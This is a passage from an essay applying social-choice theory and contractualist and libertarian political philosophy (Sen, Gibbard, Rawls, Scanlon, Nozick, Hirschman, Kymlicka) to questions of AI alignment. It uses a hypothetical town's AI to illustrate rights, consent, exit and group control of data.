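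*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of Sen's conflict in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and argues that restricting people's preferences is not an easy way out. This seems right, since Pettit's kind of freedom is supposed to hold whatever other people want. If we assume that people have no preferences about each other's private choices, private rights are safe only as long as that stays true.

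### Letting people give up a right

In 1974, the philosopher Allan Gibbard kept the Pareto principle and weakened the rights instead. He appealed to the tradition of free contract, in which people may use their rights or bargain them away. Under his rule, a person waives a right when using it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to an outcome no better for her than if she hadn't used it.

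Prude could use his right to move society from "Prude reads" to "nobody reads". But Lewd would then use his own right to move it to "Lewd reads", which Prude likes least. Under Gibbard's rule, Prude therefore waives his right and ends up reading the book. Under Sen's proposal, Lewd reads it instead, even though the preferences are the same.

Gibbard's result is attractive if the two men really make a deal, but the rule doesn't require one. If Prude's ranking implies that he would do better to waive his right, the rule treats him as if he had waived it. This is hypothetical consent, and an AI that used the rule would turn on Ruth's companion mode because it had calculated that she ought to agree. A real trade would also need some way to ensure that Prude read the book after promising to.

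A small, seemingly sensible change can also make the rule fail. Jerry Kelly objected that people shouldn't have to waive a right when using it would leave them as well off as before, and proposed that they waive it only when they would end up worse off. Suzumura proved that with this change, no rule can respect the remaining rights for every combination of preferences, even without the Pareto principle.

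### Rights as things people may do

Sen treats rights as concerning outcomes and depending on people's preferences. In *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, Pattanaik and Xu (2006) contrast this view with theories in which rights concern actions and apply regardless of what anyone prefers.

Robert Nozick, who also built a theory of communities that people can join and leave, took this view in 1974. He argued that exercising a right "fixes some features of the world", and that society may then choose among the remaining options. Once Prude decides not to read and Lewd decides to read, society has nothing left to rank. In the town, Ruth switches her companion off, Dan switches his on, and the other residents can vote on the power grid. Nobody's rights conflict, but society loses any authority to move Ruth and Dan to the arrangement they both prefer, so they would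 have to agree on it themselves.

Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura developed the idea in a 1992 paper that Suzumura's collection reprints. They describe rights as a game form, which lists the players, the moves each may make and the outcome of every combination of moves, but not the players' preferences. A person with a right is free to choose any of his permitted moves, and other people may have duties not to make certain moves against him. For instance, a person may accept a party invitation or stay at home, but he may not use a gun to get in uninvited.

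They use Gibbard's shirt example to explain why this is better than Sen's account. A conformist and a nonconformist each own a white shirt and a blue one. The conformist wants their shirts to match and the nonconformist wants them to differ, so whatever they wear, one of them would rather have worn his other shirt. If a right to choose your shirt means that society must reject every outcome in which you would rather have worn your other one, then society has to reject all four combinations, and the two people's rights conflict even without the Pareto principle.

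Gaertner and colleagues answer that no right has been violated. Suppose each man dresses without knowing what the other will wear, and chooses the shirt whose worst result is less bad. With the preferences in their example, the conformist picks blue and the nonconformist picks white. The conformist regrets his choice, but he made it freely, which is all the right to choose a shirt requires. A right to outcomes would also give him power over the other man's clothes, because he could rule out every combination in which the shirts differ.

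The approach also handles rights that don't depend on what the holder wants. The state may not arrest a man without a warrant even if he wants to be arrested as a martyr. A town could forbid its AI to report a resident's private conversations without a warrant, whether or not she minded.

Sen objected that people can have rights over matters they don't personally control. A Hindu may have a right to a Hindu cremation, though he can't arrange it after his death. Gaertner and colleagues accept this and allow somebody else to act as the person would have chosen. An AI agent that answers letters while its owner sleeps would be in a similar position, except that the owner can wake up and correct it.

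Defining rights as moves doesn't remove the conflict with unanimous preference. Ruth and Dan each make the permitted move that suits them better, and they still end up with an arrangement that both like less than its reverse. A survey by Yoshihara (2005) reports that some game forms meet plausible liberal standards and also have an efficient outcome as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own move. But such a game needs careful design, and two ordinary on-off switches aren't enough. Gaertner and colleagues leave aside how a society should decide which moves to permit. Residents would have to settle that together before any of them could use their switches.

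### Mishra's argument about RLHF

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Sen's theorem to AI training to examine whether raters who fairly represent all users could train a model democratically by RLHF. Raters take the place of voters, and the model's outputs take the place of social states. A rater's protected domain consists of pairs of outputs on which her preference should prevail, such as pairs that differ in whether the model avoids certain stereotypes.

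Mishra first uses an older theorem by Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that with three or more options, any voting rule that always follows unanimous preferences, ranks options consistently and compares each pair without regard to the others must make a single voter a dictator. Mishra therefore wants developers to disclose which voting rule they use. He then uses Sen's theorem to conclude that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", because a model will always violate some user's private ethical preferences. He recommends that developers align models narrowly with particular groups or tasks.

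Mishra's example doesn't produce Sen's conflict. The three possible outputs are that a political party is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that it is too complicated to fit either description. Rater A ranks the neutral answer first, "fascist" second and "not fascist" last. Rater B ranks "not fascist" first, the neutral answer second and "fascist" last. Mishra lets B decide both pairs he discusses, so A has no protected choice. There is also no unanimous preference to complete a cycle, since A prefers "fascist" to "not fascist" and B prefers the reverse. "Not fascist" therefore comes first. To reproduce Sen's cycle, B would have to rank "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and the neutral answer last. A would have to decide between "fascist" and the neutral answer, and B between "not fascist" and the neutral answer.

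Correcting the rankings fixes the example's logic but not its bigger problem, which is that what a model tells everyone about a political party is not a private matter for either rater. Sen said his liberal condition should not have much appeal for impersonal choices, such as whether to declare war on another country. If a model must give all its users the same answer, that answer is a shared decision, and no user has a good claim to make it alone.

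Suppose instead that the model can answer each user differently. Mishra's example of a private preference is a student who doesn't want a classroom AI to use language she considers racist. The AI can avoid such language in her conversations and follow another student's wishes in his. Sen's theorem then applies only if the students have strong enough preferences about each other's conversations, and even then a developer can respect both students' rights by giving up the Pareto principle. Both students might then prefer some other arrangement, as Ruth and Dan do.

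So the conclusion that a model must violate private preferences depends heavily on the model behaving the same way for everyone. Sharing one underlying model isn't enough, because it can follow different instructions from different people. Mishra's October 2023 paper treats training as a vote on a single ranking of outputs, which fits the basic method he was examining better than it fits a system that adapts to each user after training.

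He also draws more from the theorem than it proves. The theorem shows that any rule will fail for *some* combination of preferences, not that it will fail for the people who actually use a given model. If those people have no nosy preferences, there may be no conflict. Serving smaller groups doesn't guarantee an escape either, because two people are enough for the paradox. Prude and Lewd could both be students in the classroom that a developer built a narrow model for. Narrow alignment helps if the members of a group have similar wishes, or if each group contains one person.

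Two of Mishra's practical points still hold. People can't assess a voting rule that developers don't disclose, and a model won't respect a private preference that nobody has specified. The second point is especially important for users whose views no rater shares.

### Private rights in alignment research up to 2026

The social-choice literature on alignment has mostly addressed other problems. Halpern and colleagues' 2026 survey has sections on the voting rule implicit in RLHF, on near-duplicate answers that distort the scores, and on how much developers can learn from sparse ratings. It also covers the limits of the reward models developers train and methods that work directly from people's comparisons. The survey's outline has no section on individual rights. Most of these problems concern how well a system combines people's preferences, whereas Sen asked which preferences it should combine.

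*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) comes closer to protecting individuals. It considers AI decisions that affect several people and assumes that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. A planner can then look for the policy that produces the most total welfare while keeping the harm to any individual or group below a limit. The paper illustrates the method with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

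A limit on harm does not give people a right to decide. If Ruth only mildly dislikes companion mode, a planner could turn it on for her without exceeding the limit, whereas a protected sphere would let her refuse for any reason or none. The limit might also protect too much. If the planner's measure of Ruth's welfare includes her distress at what Dan does with his assistant, his private choice could count as a harm to her, and the planner might have to switch his companion off. Before the limit is set, somebody would need to decide which of her losses count. Cederborg's proposal, Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence (SPADI), would give Dan a say in that by letting each person influence which preferences about them an AI adopts.

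## Agreement nobody could reasonably refuse, from Rawls in 1971 to AI contractualism

Contractualists decide which of Ruth's losses count by imagining people looking for rules under fair conditions, and asking whether anyone in that situation would have good reason to refuse a given rule. Locke's test was whether she had agreed to it. Under the contractualist test, a rule that nobody would have good reason to refuse binds Ruth even if she refuses it.

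### Choosing without knowing who you are

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, talents, religion or idea of a good life, so nobody can pick a principle because it favours people like himself. Rawls argued that they would agree on two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes in their later wording. Under the first, everyone has an equal right to the basic liberties. Under the second, social and economic inequalities must attach to positions that everyone has a fair chance of reaching, and must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

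The economist John Harsanyi had already used the same kind of ignorance to reach a different result. Neuman (2026) explains in *Justice After Identity* that someone who maximises her expected welfare, with an equal chance of being anybody, will choose as a utilitarian would. Suppose one way of running the town's AI gives 90 residents 10 units of welfare each and the other 10 residents 2 each, while another gives all 100 residents 7. Harsanyi's chooser takes the unequal arrangement because its average is higher, at 9.2. Rawls's chooser compares the worst position in each and takes the equal one. Rawls thought this caution made sense because people behind the veil can't assign probabilities to the positions they might hold, and some of those positions could be intolerable. The veil alone therefore doesn't determine which principles people would choose.

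The veil of ignorance does guarantee that the choosers agree. Because it hides everything that distinguishes them, they all reason alike, and Rawls said we could treat the choice as that of one person picked at random. This avoids the problem that defeats bargaining in large groups, since nobody can exaggerate her stakes if she doesn't know what they are. But it also excludes much of what Ruth wanted to say. If she believes that machines shouldn't pose as friends, that belief is part of her idea of a good life, so she can't use it behind the veil. Rawls would reply that the basic liberties let her live by that idea once the veil lifts. However, those liberties don't give her a say over what the AI does for everybody else.

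### Comparing complaints one at a time

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon lets people know who they are when they judge principles. A principle fails if someone could reasonably reject it as a basis for free and informed agreement. Whether she could depends on how the burden it puts on her compares with the burdens that the alternatives would put on others.

In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) summarise Scanlon's conditions for an admissible objection to a principle. The objection must be personal, so it has to concern what the principle does to somebody. It must be individual, so people can't add their complaints together. It must also be generic, so anyone in the same position could raise it, whatever their particular tastes.

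Scanlon's best-known example concerns whether many small harms can outweigh one large one. An accident at a television station has trapped a technician, Jones, under equipment that is giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If they added up the viewers' annoyance, a large enough audience would outweigh Jones. Scanlon instead compares Jones with one viewer at a time, and no viewer loses anything close to what Jones is suffering. The number of people can still matter when the harms are similar. If rescuers can save either one stranger or two, the second of the two could reasonably reject a principle under which her presence made no difference.

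To apply this test to the town's reporting rule, suppose the residents are considering three versions of it. Ruth breaks local rules by lighting bonfires. Nadia's former husband has told the AI that he plans to attack her. Omar plots crime novels with the AI's help, and Priya likes a tidy town.

| Complaint of | If the AI reports every broken rule | If it reports nothing | If it reports only serious threats to others |
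|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Constant surveillance in her own garden | None | A slight loss of privacy |
| Nadia | Constant surveillance | She may die for lack of a warning | A slight loss of privacy |
| Omar | Constant surveillance and many false alarms | None | Police may question him by mistake |
| Priya | Constant surveillance, which she hardly minds | Some smoke | Some smoke |

Nadia can reasonably reject the rule under which the AI reports nothing, because nobody has a comparable complaint against reporting serious threats. Ruth can reasonably reject the rule under which it reports everything, because she would lose her privacy at home so that other people could avoid some smoke. It makes no difference whether one neighbour or 90 dislike the smoke. That leaves the rule under which the AI reports only serious threats. Omar could still reject a version in which the AI calls the police before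 any human has read the conversation, as long as a quick check wouldn't delay a warning to Nadia.

Nadia's complaint is so strong partly because we know that she is the one in danger. Suppose that only one resident in 100,000 is ever in her position. Before anyone knows who that will be, each resident has only a small complaint against silence, and the loss of privacy might outweigh it. Contractualists disagree about whether to compare complaints at that point or after we know who is in danger, and the answer makes a large difference to any AI that watches many people for rare dangers.

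This test is quite valuable to Ruth. Her objection to the bonfire reports defeats the rule for everyone, even if 99 people want the reports. This resembles a veto, but its force comes from the strength of the objection. Any resident could have raised it, and it would have counted even if Ruth had kept quiet. If she also objects to reports about serious threats, the town owes her a justification, which Nadia's safety provides. The town doesn't owe her an opt-out, because Nadia's former husband would want one too.

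The same test supports an opt-out when the town can offer one with little burden on other residents. Ruth could reasonably reject a rule that made the AI address everyone in a chummy tone, since her neighbours would lose almost nothing if it spoke to her differently.

### An idealised veto for everyone

Gerald Gaus gave individual dissent more weight in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). He imagined idealised versions of the people a rule would bind. They reason well but keep their own values, which may differ widely. Each compares the rule with having no rule on that matter. If even one of them has better reason to prefer no rule, the rule fails, and people who keep enforcing it are merely pushing others around.

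Scanlon requires Ruth's objection to be strong enough when weighed against other people's complaints, while Gaus requires it to follow from her own values when she reasons well. Suppose a resident's religion teaches that nobody should build a machine that informs on people. Her objection may look weak compared with the danger Nadia faces, and she may care about Nadia too. But if her values still favour no reporting over limited reporting, then on Gaus's view she defeats the rule for the whole town.

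Few rules might survive in a town with many outlooks, though Gaus thought this danger was smaller than it looks because, on many matters, having no rule is bad by almost anyone's standards. Everyone may then prefer any of several rules to none while disagreeing about which is best. He left the choice among those rules to social evolution. Once enough people follow one rule, everyone else has reason to follow it too, so Ruth could be bound by whichever of those rules she likes least.

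Gaus also relied on private jurisdictions, such as property and privacy, within which each person decides for herself. He defended them partly as a way of living with disagreement. If each resident controls her own assistant's companion mode, residents don't have to agree on whether artificial friends are good for people, only on where each person's jurisdiction ends. Agreeing on that boundary is much harder for reporting, because Nadia's safety depends on what her former husband says in his own home. Private jurisdictions hardly help with the power grid.

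Gaus's test is close to the universal veto that Buchanan and Tullock analysed, but it avoids the haggling and bluffing because nobody actually votes. An idealised version of Ruth decides instead, and the real Ruth may think that version has her values wrong.

### Consent that nobody gave

In 1973 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. He described a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know it was valuable. If he learns its worth on Tuesday, it would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin concluded that Rawls's imagined agreement must depend on another argument, which he took to be that people have a right to equal concern and respect.

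Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, isn't sure this is fair to Rawls but takes the general problem seriously. Consenting means using a power, and an unused power has no effect. A runner who would have won under other conditions doesn't get the medal. Hypothetical consent may also be redundant. If an unconscious patient would accept a blood transfusion because she wants to live, her doctors could act on that reason without mentioning consent.

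Enoch nevertheless thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. He compares two unconscious patients who need blood and would benefit equally from surviving. One is a Christian Scientist who would refuse the blood on religious grounds, but neither patient has said anything. There still seems to be some moral difference between treating them, and the natural explanation is that only one would have agreed.

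This case also helps answer the charge of redundancy. The first patient might accept the blood because she fears death, trusts doctors or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whichever of these is true, the fact that she would agree justifies it, not her particular reason. Enoch thinks this reply works better for a condition such as "if she were conscious" than for "if he were rational". When we ask what a rational person would accept, we may already be judging which reasons he ought to have. Contractualist tests that depend on what is *reasonable* seem to have the same weakness.

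Enoch separates two things people want from autonomy. One is to avoid alienation, which comes from living in ways that conflict with their deepest commitments, and the other is sovereignty, or the final say. He argues that hypothetical consent can help with alienation but cannot provide sovereignty. A good prediction of Ruth's answer is useful if the AI has to act for her while she is under anaesthetic, but it can't replace her agreement when she is awake and saying no.

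### A veil of ignorance in the laboratory

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, brought this tradition into AI alignment in 2020. He argued that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, and that Rawls's veil of ignorance might be one way to find them. If developers instead looked for the true moral theory and built it into machines, people who reject that theory would have to live under it.

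*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies that tested this. The researchers recruited 2,508 people and kept 2,101 after exclusions. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four with the help of an AI assistant. The other three players were bots, which participants knew in only one of the studies. Some fields had many more trees than others. Participants had to decide whether the assistant should help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping players with good fields. One group chose behind the veil, before learning which field they had, and a control group chose afterwards.

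In the second study, with 890 recruits, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst-off by 2.6. The multiplier was 2.2 in a version where participants moved a character around a virtual field, and 9.3 and 4.5 in two smaller studies with wide margins of error. In the fifth study, the researchers labelled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them in words, and found no clear effect.

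They also asked participants to choose again after a random change of field. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66% of the veil group kept to their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. The veil had no such effect on people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose. Of these, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept to their choice.

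Many participants seem to have thought about fairness, whereas Harsanyi's chooser thinks about her own prospects. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness explained 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk explained only 6.5%.

This is decent evidence that hiding people's positions makes them more impartial, but weaker evidence that a veil can produce agreement. Most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, but not all did, and each chose without needing anyone else's approval. The stakes were low, with a harvesting bonus of at most £1.50. The veil also hid only their fields and left their moral beliefs in place. Ruth's quarrel with her neighbours is mostly about beliefs, so hiding her position in the town might not change her mind about the AI.

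These participants at least made an actual choice. Dworkin's objection would apply again if a developer used their choices to bind people who had never taken part.

### Negotiating standards, or simulating the negotiation

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. This requires less agreement than settling on values in general. Ruth and her neighbours would need to agree on how a good assistant behaves and, separately, on how a good grid controller behaves.

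Such a negotiation needs more than votes or ratings. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a preference ranking contains no reasons. Someone who puts career before family has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or is giving in to pressure. If one group ranks free speech above moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings make a reasoned disagreement look like a difference in taste. The ratings used in RLHF also contain no reasons, so nobody could apply Scanlon's test to them.

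In 2022 Gabriel argued that AI used in a society's main institutions must meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling argued that alignment means treating people's claims fairly. They criticised the views that an AI should simply follow its users' intentions, or be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither view takes seriously the need to justify the AI's behaviour to the people it affects. On their account, the right principles are those that a fair process produces.

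A fair process that includes everyone is slow, and an AI may have seconds to act. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach. A system could apply an existing rule when a case is ordinary, simulate a negotiation when it is unusual, and involve real people when a problem is new and affects many of them. It would choose the method that best balances the quality of the result against the time and effort required.

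Unlike Scanlon, they base their ideal agreement on mutual benefit, and suggest measuring it by multiplying everyone's gains over what they would have without an agreement. Suppose one arrangement gives Ruth and Dan 4 units each, and another gives Ruth 1 and Dan 9. The second has the larger total, but its product is 9 and the first's is 16, so the equal arrangement is preferred. An arrangement that gives Ruth nothing scores zero, however much Dan gains. Multiplying protects Ruth better than adding would, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. If the AI already reports everything, even a small reduction in reporting counts as a gain for her. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a version centred on impartial deliberation instead.

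Levine and colleagues tested the approach by giving several language models 240 cases, half easy and half hard. In the hard cases, breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone involved. In one, an AI agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. Models did badly on the hard cases when told to follow rules. They were almost always right when told to simulate a negotiation, but their answers were much longer. When told to pick a method for each case, they fell between the two, with high accuracy and shorter answers than negotiation produced.

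"Right" here means that a model gave the answer the researchers had written down. They assumed that an owner would waive her rights if she came out ahead, and the experiment included no real owners who could disagree. It therefore shows that models can carry out this kind of reasoning when told to, but not that they can predict what people would accept.

The distinction matters in another of their examples, a town that bans noise after 10 pm. If all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, Levine and colleagues think an AI that understands the purpose of the ban could justify an exception. That seems right, because the AI would be acting on real consent. An AI that only predicted the neighbours' consent might miss an objection from a couple with a newborn.

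### Who decides what is reasonable?

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues stay closer to Scanlon, and their worked example shows how much the result depends on the weights assigned. A home assistant knows that a man has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it has to decide whether to tell another person, perhaps his partner. His privacy has a weight of 3, and the partner's interest in making informed choices has a weight of 2. The program compares only the strongest reason on each side, so the assistant keeps the secret. Adding ten relatives with a weight of 2 each wouldn't change the result, but raising the partner's weight to 4 would.

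Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect designers to usually set these weights or infer them from context. If people set their own, they could inflate them to win, and the same incentive to exaggerate undermines bargaining over compensation. The weights are also in some tension with Scanlon's demand for generic reasons, because a man who is unusually bothered by cigarettes gets a higher one. The researchers acknowledge that their link between the stronger argument and a *reasonable* rejection is only informal. Someone still has to decide what deserves a higher weight before the program can compare them.

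Neuman suggests that a language model could approach Rawls's impartiality from the opposite direction, by absorbing many people's viewpoints instead of hiding them. A model might also seem a fairer judge than a designer because it has no class, income or childhood of its own to protect. But Neuman warns that training can produce calm, moderate answers that conceal incompatible views, and that treating those answers as neutral would make one morality the standard for judging the rest. A model trained this way could easily treat an unusual objection as unreasonable, which Scanlon's test is supposed to prevent, since a lone objector can be right.

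Simulated agreement can also hide people's disagreements. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that real conflicts of value should stay visible while people deliberate. In a 2025 article summarised by their research group, MINT, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to make morally controversial outputs well justified or politically legitimate when reasonable people disagree. Simulated bargaining doesn't obviously do better if the developer chooses the bargainers, their weights and the test.

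Simulation could still help find objections. It might have revealed Omar's problem before the police came to his door, so the town could have asked him about it. If the simulation is wrong, the town has wasted a conversation. Using it to declare that Ruth agrees is much riskier, because a mistake takes away her say. Enoch's argument implies that even a correct prediction can't replace her say.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) describes people as having "procedural standing" if they have some influence over a system that affects them and can challenge, change or block what others decide about it, including which categories it uses. Suppose the town's AI has recorded Ruth's objection to reporting as a privacy concern with a weight of 2. She may think the weight is too low. She may also think the category is wrong, because her concern is that reporting will stop neighbours from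 trusting one another. Unless she can correct both the weight and the category, the simulation will address an objection she never made.

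## Leaving one group for another, from Nozick in 1974 to value-agreement algorithms

Ruth could spend years correcting how the town's AI records her objections and might still lose, so she could instead find people who want the same kind of AI and live with them under rules they choose together. Robert Nozick, who answered Sen by treating rights as permissions to act, gave the best-known defence of this option in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

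### A framework for many utopias

Nozick listed some three dozen people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Hugh Hefner and the baseball manager Casey Stengel, and asked what single kind of society would be best for them all. He did not believe there could be one. He proposed a framework in which anyone may start a community, join any that will admit them, and leave, but nobody may force their own idea of the good life on others.

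Nozick also argued that even if there were one best society, nobody could work out what it is just by thinking. People would have to try out many communities, leave or alter the ones they dislike, and copy the ones that work. He called this a filter and contrasted it with design. He also insisted that people actually try the ideas out rather than only simulate them on a computer. A company that writes one constitution for all its users is mostly designing. It would be filtering if groups of users wrote their own constitutions and people could move between groups.

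Starting from individuals doesn't mean that everyone has to live as an individualist. Nozick's communities may ban books, share all their income or protect members from their own bad choices, because people can agree to restrictions that a government would have no right to impose on them. This is probably the strongest argument for having an AI start from each person's will. If 40 residents want a strict AI with the same rules for every member, they can agree to have one. If the town starts from a collective rule, those 40 need permission from the other 60. (Yudkowsky, who was thinking about a very powerful AI, argued for the collective start instead.)

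Nozick's communities don't have to let members opt out of particular rules while staying. A kibbutz may refuse to exempt anyone from equal sharing, even if an exemption would be easy to arrange. He argued that a nation must allow such exemptions. His reason for the difference was that members of a small community, unlike citizens of a nation, can't avoid seeing a nonconformist every day. He added that a small community may own its land jointly, which a nation does not, and that these two differences generally go together.

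The two tests lead to different results for an AI service. Its millions of users never meet, so under the first test each of them should be able to opt out of a rule. But a single company owns the system, so under the second test it may set whatever terms it likes. Nozick considered a similar case, whether a village majority may ban offensive behaviour on public streets, which nobody owns privately, and admitted that he had no clear answer.

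Nozick also saw that telling an unhappy member to leave a community is a worse answer than telling someone who dislikes its rules not to join. Someone who has spent half her life in a community has friends there, and the community may have changed around her. His remedy was a contract, made before she joins, that requires the community to compensate her if it departs from an agreed structure. She could use the money to move. Ruth might ask for the same protection against changes to her new group's AI, but few chatbot users can negotiate such a contract.

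### Who can actually leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas took free association further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), where he describes a free society as a set of overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that Kukathas values freedom of association partly because it lets people who don't care about freedom live by their conscience, whether or not they chose their beliefs. Each association sets and enforces its own rules, and members who won't comply leave or face exclusion.

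Kukathas doubts that even Nozick's minimal state could maintain such an arrangement. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, he argues that its taxes might destroy communities that produce little surplus, and that a state that guarantees exit must also decide what exit involves. He prefers anarchy, which would depend heavily on a right to leave that no state enforces.

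Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, objected in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that this right is often least useful to the people who need it most. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and grow up believing that they should obey. Such a woman may have no way to earn a living outside the group and may barely be able to imagine living there. Kukathas holds that a person can be free to leave even if she would lose a great deal by leaving. But he accepts in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013) that the nature and scope of the right depend on the group, the person's standing in it, and the society she would enter.

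Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of protecting conscience but side with Okin on this point. They argue that a right to leave unhindered is not enough if people lack the capabilities to use it. This seems right, at least if exit is supposed to justify the rules. Nozick's theory relies on people's decisions to stay as evidence that a community suits them. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, points out that these decisions are evidence only when members can leave without loss or difficulty and nobody coerces them. Otherwise people may stay in a community they think second-rate because moving isn't worth the trouble. This is the problem Hume raised with his sleeping passenger, applied to communities smaller than a state.

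The prospect of losing property can also deter people from leaving a group. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a claim by two men for a share of the communal assets of the Hutterite colony that had expelled them. An AI group could deter its members from leaving in a similar way. If Ruth's assistant has ten years of her letters, medical questions and habits in its memory, and the group keeps them when she leaves, she will hesitate to go.

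Outsiders sometimes create these costs of leaving. Zucker (2022) argues in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* that scholars who debate whether to leave groups alone or intervene have overlooked how the state itself helps make group members vulnerable. A town that offered public services only through its own AI would trap people in the same way, even if it let them resign freely. The right to leave a group also doesn't include a right to join another, since groups can usually exclude people.

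Children are an even harder case because they never joined. Nozick thought that someone must make sure they learn about other ways of life, and he recognised that their parents' community might not want them to. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A community that raised its children with its own AI could go much further than the Amish did, because the AI could answer every question a child asked without ever mentioning the outside world. If the community's rules are legitimate because members can leave, the rules for children's AI can't be left entirely to the community.

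### What happens to those who stay

Suppose the town is considering a rule that lets the AI discuss anything with any adult. Sixty residents rate the rule 10 out of 10 and forty rate it 0, so the mean rating is 6. Twenty of the objectors leave and set up a stricter AI of their own. The mean among the remaining 80 rises to 7.5, although neither the rule nor anyone's rating has changed.

The 20 objectors who stayed have less power than before, because their side has shrunk from 40% to 25%. If the town requires a two-thirds majority, the 40 objectors could have blocked the rule, but the 20 can't. A developer who watched only the average rating would think the system was improving, and if she retrained the AI on the remaining users' choices, she would push it further from what the 20 want.

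The economist Albert Hirschman studied this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Hirschman noticed that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, though they would also have complained most effectively. For example, when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, the public schools lose their best critics.

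Exit can also strengthen voice, because managers pay more attention to a complaint from someone who could leave, particularly if she is loyal enough to give them time to respond. But this doesn't help the people Okin worried about, because they can't threaten to leave and the neighbours who might have made that threat on their behalf have already gone.

The 20 leavers should still be free to leave the town, because they are better off with their own AI and it would be odd to keep them there as allies for somebody else. But an opt-out is a poor substitute for protecting a minority within the group, and developers should ask people why they left before treating the ratings of those who remain as a success.

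### Groups that ask for control

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished external protections from internal restrictions, a distinction that helps decide which group requests to grant. External protections shield a group from the larger society's decisions, for instance by reserving land or guaranteeing the use of a language. Internal restrictions limit what the group's own members may do. Kymlicka thought liberals should often support protections and generally oppose restrictions on members' basic liberties. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, describes his view that a group can protect itself from outsiders without threatening its members' autonomy, but she thinks the problems with cultural rights are much deeper than the conflicts he discusses. Kymlicka admitted that a protection can restrict members as a side effect. For example, if a community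 holds its land in common to stop outsiders from buying it, no member can mortgage her part of it.

Māori organisations in New Zealand have made some of the best-documented requests for collective control of AI. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that many Māori regard data as a *taonga*, or treasure, and that the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority over such treasures. Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster founded by northern tribes, built speech-recognition tools for the Māori language. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that about 2,500 people gave it 310 hours of recordings in ten days. Te Hiku promised to act as guardian of the recordings and told contributors that they still owned their audio.

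Te Hiku writes this guardianship into its licences. Anyone who wants access to its language-processing interface must sign a binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text and speech. These are mainly external protections. But the agreement covers everyone who signs, so it would presumably also stop a Māori developer from using the interface to build a rival collection, much as holding land in common stops a member from mortgaging it.

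A second project raises the question of who speaks for the group. Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng at the University of Waikato built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from under eight hours of recordings by one woman, Ngaringi Katipa, who consented and was paid. IEEE Spectrum's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the voice belongs to her under ordinary intellectual property rules. In 1News' *What is real?* (2025), Keegan said instead that the speaker legally gives up her right to it. He thinks ownership is the wrong question from a Māori perspective, because the voice came down to Katipa from her ancestors, and her family, her clan and three tribes all have a say in protecting it for later generations. He has not released the voice publicly and is discussing guardianship with the tribes.

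Nozick could accept most of this as a contract between adults. He would find it harder to accept Kukutai and Keegan's claim that the collective's rights don't come from its members' consent at all. Katipa's grandchildren, for example, have an interest in the voice but can't sign a contract. If Kukutai and Keegan are right, an AI that starts with individuals and lets groups form only on request isn't neutral, because it treats a group's authority as something individuals give it and can take back.

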